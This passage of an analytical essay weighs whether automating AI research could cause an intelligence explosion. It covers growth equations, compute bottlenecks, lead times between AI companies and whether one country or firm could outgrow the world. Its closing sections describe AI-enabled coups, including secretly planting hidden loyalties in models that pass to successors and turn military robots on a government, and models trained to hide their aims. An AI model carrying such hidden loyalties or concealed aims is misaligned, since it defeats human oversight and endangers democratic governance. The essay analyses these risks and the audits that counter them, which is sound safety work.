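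Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, converted these estimates into a forecast. Its authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the returns exponent is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They start from an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and nothing else held it up, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The same equation makes progress infinitely fast less than two months later, so it must stop being accurate at about the time it predicts the fastest progress.

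I would not put much weight on the 17 months. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Jones's crowding effect keeps λ at 1 or below. The estimate may be this high partly because computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the ratio upwards. If we keep their ratio but limit λ to 1, the exponent falls to 1.28 and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Cunningham and colleagues use a slower estimate of software progress, with efficiency tripling each year, or doubling every seven and a half months. Starting from that rate, the tenfold speed-up takes a little over three years.

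Eth and Davidson reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if nobody added any hardware. Davidson has also described how he adjusts the historical ratio for what it leaves out. At one intermediate step he put it at about 3, then lowered it again because hardware has grown so much in recent years. Each new scale of hardware may have made new discoveries easy for researchers, and a loop that ran on software alone would not get that help.

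Some direct evidence supports this worry. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 times a year at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the developer also has the computing power to exploit them, so capability would stop rising soon after the supply of chips stopped growing. They also offer a more optimistic reading, in which researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large computers while computers kept getting larger, and might find other kinds if that growth stopped.

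Some omissions tend to make estimates of the loop's strength too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main stage of training, and better tools for the finished model to use. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

### Scarce computing power

OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI systems doing research would need experiments too. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

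Economists often describe inputs that need each other with a formula like this one, in which L is research labour, C is computing power, and both start at 1:

pace of progress = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ) times the original. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times the original pace, close to the figure of about 30 that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives for an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. But the ceiling is about a thousand times the original pace at ρ = −0.1, and only four times at ρ = −0.5. In 2025 Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of computing and labour to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing with labour, but their results were inconclusive.

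Even a ceiling of 30 would allow three decades of software progress in a year, which is hardly reassuring.

Eth and Davidson reply that the same chips can run more experiments as algorithms improve, because better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run on the same chips, the number of experiments per researcher stays the same.

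The reply fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute an experiment needs, but it also enables a more powerful frontier model, and the experiment must then grow to match. On the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven explosion would not be possible in that case. They add that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and could perhaps learn to do it better. So the disagreement is largely about how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which AI companies could test.

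Other bottlenecks could end a burst of progress early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's share to zero, the other would still need as much computing power as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a growth spurt, and think it most likely where a computer can easily check the results. They also distinguish the narrow skills that help AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A system might become very good at speeding up its own training without getting much better at the skills a company would need to dominate other industries.

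A company limited by computing power could earn money and buy more chips. This loop already exists. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite the bottlenecks. But this loop is slower, because somebody has to build the factories, and it depends on customers and suppliers, as Hanson would expect.

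### Generation time

Progress is continuous in the growth equation, but an AI company has to finish a model before it can help build the next one. Ord argues that the loop's generation time has been neglected.

If every turn of the loop takes three months, A is finite at any given date, because the loop has turned a finite number of times and each turn has added a finite amount. This is true however large the improvements are. For example, if each turn adds A² to A, the number of digits in A roughly doubles every three months. That is far faster than exponential growth, but only the continuous equation with r = 2 reaches infinity in finite time, not this stepwise version.

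A loop can reach an asymptote only if its turns shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Turns of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on fit into a single year, but the total of turns lasting a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on grows without limit. If the turns shorten fast enough, the same fixed gain on every turn is sufficient.

This makes Hanson's remark about short cycles and strong aid more precise. Strong aid can make growth faster than exponential, but growth can have a vertical asymptote only if the cycles keep getting shorter.

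Training time could start to matter by the third doubling. In Chan and colleagues' average figures, the first three doublings take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, while the largest training runs can take three months or more. Once progress was ten times as fast as today, a company that still needed three months to train each model would have to make each one about a hundred times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. Improving a model after its main training would avoid some of the delay, and more efficient training would shorten it, but no one knows by how much.

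AI research contains loops of very different lengths. Ord estimates that it takes decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months to design a better main training run, and seconds to rewrite the software that lets a model use tools. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that research would speed up as machines replaced people, then grow exponentially at a much faster but steady rate once each round of improvement could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

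A takeover doesn't require an asymptote, however. Ord notes that if AI made progress only ten times as fast, we would get a decade's worth every year. A group's generation time matters to getting far ahead mainly relative to the time others need to copy its improvements. If copying took a year, a group with a three-month loop would complete four turns before its rivals caught up with the first, and one with a one-week loop would complete 52.

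Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on the returns over the whole course of improvement. An exponent above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but it could fall later, and an exponent below 1 could rise.

### What AI companies report

The most direct figures on the present loop come from the AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. Claude led 1 percent of the company's AI research and development, with only high-level human supervision, in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure.

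If Claude did that quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only about a third faster. The trend in Claude's share is more striking than its current level, though five months is a short time to judge it by.

At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 by late August, according to a company chart described on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing that went to coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. These figures are evidence that the company values AI's help, but neither measures how much more research got done.

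In a survey by Anthropic, its staff reported being about four times as productive with its model Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic estimated that such gains would have to be roughly ten times as large as those it observed to double the overall pace of AI progress.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, challenges that conversion in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It estimates that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, so a fortyfold gain would much more than double it. By that estimate, a real fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled the pace. Researchers may overestimate how much AI helps them, or faster work may add less to progress than Redwood thinks. In either case, the survey figure is a poor measure of the loop's strength.

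### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as a whole. They ask whether progress would accelerate even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Such acceleration, which they call self-sustaining, happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

The first is the return to research, the historical ratio of growth in training efficiency to growth in research effort. They put it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much AI capability rises when training becomes more efficient. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much more research gets done when AI gains a point on the index. They found almost no data on this, so they calculated the minimum needed to keep the loop going, which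 is about 15 percent more research per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would double the amount of research.

They compared this with a rough estimate of the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. If researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9 percent. A doubling of efficiency would then raise research by a little less than half, and the product would be about 0.56. They think fourfold is probably an overestimate. In a survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent a point.

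The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown, and published estimates of that growth vary widely. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (main training, small scale) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (main training, largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
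| 3 times (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all software) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all software, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

The loop would already be above the threshold if efficiency growth matched the highest estimate and the gain were fourfold. With a twofold gain, it would be below the threshold in every row.

Another reason for doubt is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 19 percent, enough to cross their threshold. So their calculation is better evidence about the past year and a half than about the present. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

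*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why the speed of AI progress could mislead us about whether the loop is strong enough to run away. In its model, the threshold depends on how strong the feedback is compared with the rate at which research gets harder. A loop can cross that threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the loop is still below it.

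Recent progress may be a case of the latter. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three of four measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, skills that AI companies have deliberately trained their models in. On the fourth, models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch found no acceleration there, though it cautions that it had little early data for that measure. If AI were speeding up research in general, we would expect broader gains.

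### Outside tests of AI researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. They can still show which parts of the work AI does well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

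Open-ended research is harder to score, because someone has to judge whether the result is good. One automated system produced ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat laxer than in the main programme. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI do research autonomously. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste (roughly, coming up with good ideas) and carrying the ideas out. Four attempts are too few to establish a failure rate, but weak taste would fit the benchmark results, in which AI does best when it has a clear target.

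The formula for the exponent, r = 1 + λ − β, assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still have to choose the questions and recognise good answers, doubling efficiency doesn't double the workforce, and the exponent is lower. The companies' figures suggest that the human share of the work is shrinking quickly, but the outside tests suggest that what remains may be the hardest part to replace.

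### What this adds to the record

Jones's equation offers an explanation for the failure of earlier loops that doesn't depend on small insights from outsiders. Maudslay's lathes made better lathes, but neither they nor Engelbart's tools nor chip-design software increased the number of researchers, so all three loops had an exponent close to 1 − β. Hanson's record of failures is therefore good evidence that loops of that kind fade out, but much weaker evidence about a loop in which the tools are the researchers. This difference strengthens the case for giving a respectable starting probability to the narrow hypothesis from the earlier comparison, that only automated research can concentrate power.

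One historical loop may have had an exponent above 1. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. He explained this with a model in which better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The number of possible inventors therefore rises with A, as it does in the substitution that makes automated research explosive. The fit is disputed, and Hanson's separate growth modes matched his own data better than a single curve of this kind. But if Kremer was right, a runaway loop has already happened once, across the whole species, with each cycle taking a human generation.

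An AI company's loop could be much faster, but the company would also have to produce most of its progress itself. Its own improvements speed up only that in-house part, so the in-house share multiplies λ. With the averages of 1.40 and 1.01, a fully automated company would need an in-house share of at least 72 percent for its loop to accelerate without help. If the share started at half and outsiders' efforts stayed constant, two doublings of the company's own efficiency would raise it to four-fifths, which is above the threshold. If the outsiders got the same improvements, the whole field would accelerate together.

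## Whether a lead in AI would stay with one group

If one company's AI research sped up tenfold, its competitors might share the benefits within weeks, or they might fall too far behind to catch up. Hanson thought ordinary industries could help us judge which is more likely. In *Friendliness Factors*, he imagines several firms designing the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best product will be ahead of the second best and the average. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added factors of his own in comments.

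Yudkowsky objected to the word "friendliness". He wrote that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it didn't kill people or order them around. How large a lead is and how the leader uses it are separate questions, and Hanson's list covers only the size.

### What makes a lead large

Leads tend to be large when innovation is lumpy, meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. If a product's quality is the average of many independent choices, the spread between competitors shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. Firms that each make 10,000 choices will then differ a hundredth as much as firms that each make one.

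The size of a lead also depends on the number of competitors. If their results follow a bell curve, the better of two firms will on average be 1.13 standard deviations ahead of the other, while the best of ten will on average be 0.54 ahead of the second. But if a few discoveries are worth far more than all the rest, extra competitors can make the winner's lead larger, because one of them is more likely to find something that nobody else has.

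Leaked ideas narrow a lead, especially if competitors share standards, because a firm can more easily copy an idea from a product that works like its own. Yudkowsky added that people's willingness to share depends on what they think they are competing for. Engelbart could share the mouse with fellow scientists without losing much. AI projects with different values have less reason to share, particularly if they expect whichever finishes first to take everything.

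Interdependence also keeps leads smaller, because when one firm wins, its suppliers gain too. Hanson mentions firms that own large shares in one another, which may mind less if a competitor wins. For example, Google rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of the company, so it would gain something even if Anthropic's models beat Google's.

Cumulative advantage helps a leader stay ahead, since a firm that wins one round has more resources for the next. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AI systems. He thought the most important factors were cumulative advantage and recursivity, the speed of a competitor's feedback loop. Hanson wasn't sure he understood what recursivity meant, and he didn't see why AI systems should have more cumulative advantage than human toolmakers. One answer comes from the growth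 equation. If its returns exponent is above 1 for each project separately, the project that is ahead also improves at a faster percentage rate, so its lead grows without any theft or sabotage.

### How lumpy technology has been

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers measured how many years early each new data point came, based on the earlier trend. For example, if a measure has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years early, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the trend.

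AI Impacts (2019) found ten events that produced large, robust jumps in at least one measure. About a third of the trends it studied contained such a jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts had no formal procedure for choosing cases and looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped.

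A team can evidently make a huge leap on one measure and gain very little power from it. AI Impacts estimates that the first nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, and that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But the cable failed within weeks, and the bombs were not clearly better than ordinary explosives in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size but lost money carrying passengers.

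Neither of the AI trends in the study showed a jump of more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, and the other was accuracy at recognising images up to 2012, when a program called AlexNet won the main competition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten years is a very high threshold in a field that moves so fast, and the image trend was based on only two earlier years of results.

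Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a jump worth ten years of progress, the minimum AI Impacts counts as a moderate discontinuity, would be 140 points. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, about 161. Even if a company had made that 35-point gain overnight, it would have equaled only two and a half years of progress at the recent pace, too little to meet the threshold.

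In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that academic progress is not lumpy in any field, judging by how often researchers cite each paper, and that most innovation consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones. This fits what happened to Engelbart and the machine-tool makers. But citations measure only what people publish, so they can't show how much a team might gain from a discovery it kept to itself.

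### Lags in past races

Even if innovation comes in small steps rather than large jumps, one group will usually be slightly ahead. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers how large such leads are by listing the dates when different countries first had nuclear bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. He concludes that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical for strategically important technologies.

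The United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, and about five to match American missiles that carried several warheads aimed at separate targets. Countries further behind often took much longer. In 2003, China first put a person into orbit, 42 years after the Soviet Union did.

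Bostrom compares these lags with the time an AI project might need to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it takes decades, several projects will be going through it at once. He thinks either outcome is possible if it takes months or a few years.

These races were mostly between governments that spent heavily and tried to keep their work secret. AI companies sell access to their models and hire one another's staff, so we might expect shorter lags.

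### The present gaps

GPT-4 led the capabilities index for about a year. Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, at a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

These figures count models, so they make a company's lead look shorter than it is when one of its models overtakes another. OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's o1-mini on Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models in December 2024, and no other company's model joined the list until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. By then, OpenAI had led for over six months.

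Still, a lead of seven weeks leaves little time for a takeover. Suppose a rival reaches human level at a random time after the leader does, with a median wait of seven weeks. If the leader needed two weeks to go from human level to far beyond it, the chance that the rival would reach human level before the leader finished would be about 18 percent. The chance would be about 72 percent if the leader needed three months, and over 99 percent if it needed a year.

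Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are further behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points. The figures in months and points are hard to reconcile, since eight points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. American models have led the index since 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months over that time, with a range of four to fourteen.

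Private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, suggest that these estimates of the lag are too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. The private figure may be too high, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well.

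Following is also much cheaper than leading. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, three researchers at Forethought, note that each year the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5 times, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third. A company content to be a year behind can therefore spend about a seventh of what the leader spends. The three researchers give this as one of several reasons to expect more frontier developers in future, but they think the reasons to expect fewer are stronger. Development may cost more than most companies can pay, and a government might merge the leading projects for security.

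### Models that companies keep back

Public scores can't show which AI systems a company has internally. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 but didn't release it until June. Epoch's list includes an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score.

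Delays like these widen the gap between AI companies' staff and everyone else, but not necessarily the gap between companies. If every developer holds its models back for three months, the leader's staff are no further ahead of the next company's staff than before. But someone who relies on open models four months behind the released ones would be seven months behind the leader's staff. If research were moving at ten times its present speed, the three-month delay alone would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

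AI companies otherwise behave very differently from UberTool. They sell tools close to their best, and they need the money to pay for chips. Each sale also helps competitors, who can use the tool in their own research and train new models on what it produces. Even an announcement can reveal a lot to them. When OpenAI presented o1, it included a graph showing that the model did better the longer it computed. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

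A company might still become more like UberTool without planning to. Davidson and colleagues expect developers to withhold their most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, for safety reasons. A company short of chips might also decide that its best model was worth more as a researcher than as a product. It would then earn less from customers and learn less from them. Hanson thought these losses would cause an isolated firm to fail, but investors might fund the company for a few months.

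A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that secrets will also become easier to keep. When AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the important details, so there will be nobody for a spy to recruit or a rival to hire. This is plausible for leaks by staff, and leaks could become rarer as a result. But they could also become much more damaging, because the AI researchers would be stored as files, and a thief who copied those files would have the whole workforce.

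### Multiplying a lead

Short leads are less reassuring if research speeds up. Suppose one company automates its research and starts working at ten times the old pace, while its rival is four months behind and still working at the old pace. The rival needs four months to reach the point where the leader sped up. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace, about the time between the release of GPT-4 and the summer of 2026.

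Davidson and colleagues cite a forecast in the same range, a 40 percent chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. They compare that much progress to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

| Comparison | Gap at today's pace | Same gap at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One leading model and the next (median) | 7 weeks | 16 months |
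| Closed and open models | 4 months | 40 months |
| American and Chinese models (average) | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| American and Chinese models (widest) | 14 months | 11.7 years |

The first row probably matters most for a takeover, because the leader has to beat its closest rival, which is usually another company with a closed model.

All of these figures assume that the follower gains nothing until it reaches the threshold. If L is the original lag, s₁ the leader's pace and s₂ the follower's, the lead when the follower gets to the leader's starting point is

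L · s₁/s₂.

So the lead grows with the ratio between the two companies' speeds, and if both speed up tenfold, it stays at four months. The next table uses invented speeds to show how quickly the lead shrinks from four months in less extreme cases.

| What happens | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Lead, in months of old progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader speeds up | 10 | 1 | 40 |
| Half of the old progress came from chips that both companies buy | 5.5 | 1 | 22 |
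| The follower's own AI triples its pace | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Both of the above | 5.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Leaks bring the follower to half the leader's pace | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The follower's own speed-up seems the most certain of these. A company only four months behind would have AI that was nearly as good, and that AI would very likely help its research at least a little. Full automation might still be much more valuable than nearly full automation, since the last tasks that people do can slow down all the others. A lead would therefore probably last longer if AI's help with research jumps at a sharp threshold than if it grows smoothly.

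Shared suppliers limit how much the leader can gain from its software, though they don't speed the follower up. In the second row, half of the old progress came from better chips, which both companies keep getting at the old rate, so a tenfold speedup in the leader's software research raises its overall pace to only 5.5 times the old one. The leader could respond by outbidding its rivals for chips. Davidson and colleagues think it might also lobby for rules that restrict its rivals, or sabotage their work.

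If the follower also automates its research and both companies then move at ten times the old pace, the follower stays four months behind, a gap equal to 40 months of progress at the old pace. The leader pulls further ahead if progress keeps accelerating, but the follower catches up if progress reaches a limit. Even a four-month lead might give the leader little advantage, because the largest training runs already take three months or more, so it may have finished only one new generation of models in that time.

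### Outgrowing everyone else

A company can have much better models than its rivals without yet having power over other people. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. Most discussions of such an advantage involve weapons, but Forethought's essay, which its author calls speculative, examines whether a country could gain one peacefully by growing faster than the rest of the world.

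Ordinary growth won't do it, because two countries that grow by the same percentage each year keep the same relative size. The essay assumes that AI will make growth accelerate, since a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. In its simple model, an economy of starting size Y₀ has grown after a time t to

Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

which is the growth equation with a returns exponent of 2. Suppose that one country starts with twice the output of another. When the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by only 82 percent, and the larger is now eleven times its size.

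Trade weakens this argument considerably. Countries that trade tend to grow together, as a single economy would, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the other three quarters if they traded freely among themselves and had the same AI. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can count on outgrowing the rest. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that share, because a rise like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take the United States to about 70 percent. That assumes Britain's share rose eightfold. On Maddison's figures it only tripled, and a comparable increase in the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's would take the US share to about 52 percent.

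No country can make everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Forethought replies that a country with most of the world's output might accept a deep loss, or gradually reduce its trade with other countries. If output were doubling every year or faster, the loss would not last long.

The essay treats technological diffusion, a form of leakage, as the most serious threat to a lead. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by advising foreign factories. If they helped German factories build better robots, for example, engineers in Germany could take the robots apart to learn how they work. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, perhaps including sales to close allies.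 Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. It thinks the most likely version of this is a bloc of allies that shuts out authoritarian countries.

A successful bloc might then have trouble holding together. If 51 people out of 100 with equal shares of the economy can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form a bloc at all. But a shared ideology could keep the bloc together, and if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

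A country could make a temporary lead in AI permanent by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead would stay ahead even after its technology had spread. Other countries would have good reason to interfere before it succeeded.

### One company and the physical world

The essay also considers whether one company could outgrow everybody else, which is much closer to UberTool. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then it would have to acquire more than half of the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, before its rivals caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of this capital, so the company could not buy enough of it and would have to build machines that build more machines.

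Forethought generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of such machines and has nine months. If the machines double every month, they will be worth $512 trillion by then, which is enough. But the author expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AI reaches human level, and at that rate the company would have less than $2 trillion after nine months. He later added that a company might have far better technology than this if its AI had already gone through a rapid series of software improvements. He therefore finds the scenario more plausible than he did, but still unlikely.

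The multiplied lead doesn't help much here. A company whose research is 40 months ahead may still be only four calendar months ahead, and its mines and factories would have only those four months to expand. To grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion in that time, its machines would have to double about every two weeks. Better research could shorten the doubling time, but the company would need most of that improvement at the start of the four months.

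Governments would also see it happening. Forethought expects the company to lobby, fight antitrust cases and make officials dependent on its services. Ordinary law might well be too slow to stop it. The American government sued Google nearly four years before a judge ruled that the company had an illegal monopoly in search. But a state that saw a private company acquiring the industrial base for an army could cut off the company's electricity or seize its computers without waiting for an antitrust ruling. Foreign governments could refuse to sell it chips, or could attack its data centres.

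### Taking over a state instead

A small group that expected the government to stop it might try to capture the government first. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could make this much easier, even in an established democracy. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, which today's systems do not. They calculate that one company could run between a million and ten billion copies of such a system by 2030. The range is wide because the calculation relies on estimates of the human brain's computing power, which differ by a factor of ten thousand.

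Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials who would obey them, and Davidson and colleagues describe two ways AI could replace those people. A head of state could openly order that military and government systems be made loyal to him. Or the head of an AI company could secretly have its AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would then pass it on to their successors. If armed forces later used those models to run drones and robots, the machines could turn on the government together. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, though Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the deception was basic and easy to discover.

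A lead over rivals matters less in a coup than in a contest over factories. The plotters need only be ahead of the people who might stop them, such as auditors, legislators and generals, so they could succeed even if several companies had similar models. The competition between firms that Hanson describes would therefore protect less against a coup than against a company that tries to outgrow the world. Hanson also doubted a different case, in which a small team starts with negligible power. A president who took complete control would have started with much more. An AI company's executives would be closer to Hanson's small team, but they would still depend on an army that had already bought their systems.

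That dependence gives other people time to act. Soldiers would have to hand over many weapons to AI before a hidden loyalty could decide the outcome of a coup, and armies usually test new equipment for years, though they might test it for less time during a war. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, forbid any one person to command enough of it to stage a coup, and have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties. Competition helps with the audits, because an auditor whose tools are years behind may find nothing. Davidson and colleagues believe such measures could make the risk very low, but that a leader already close to taking power could remove many of them.
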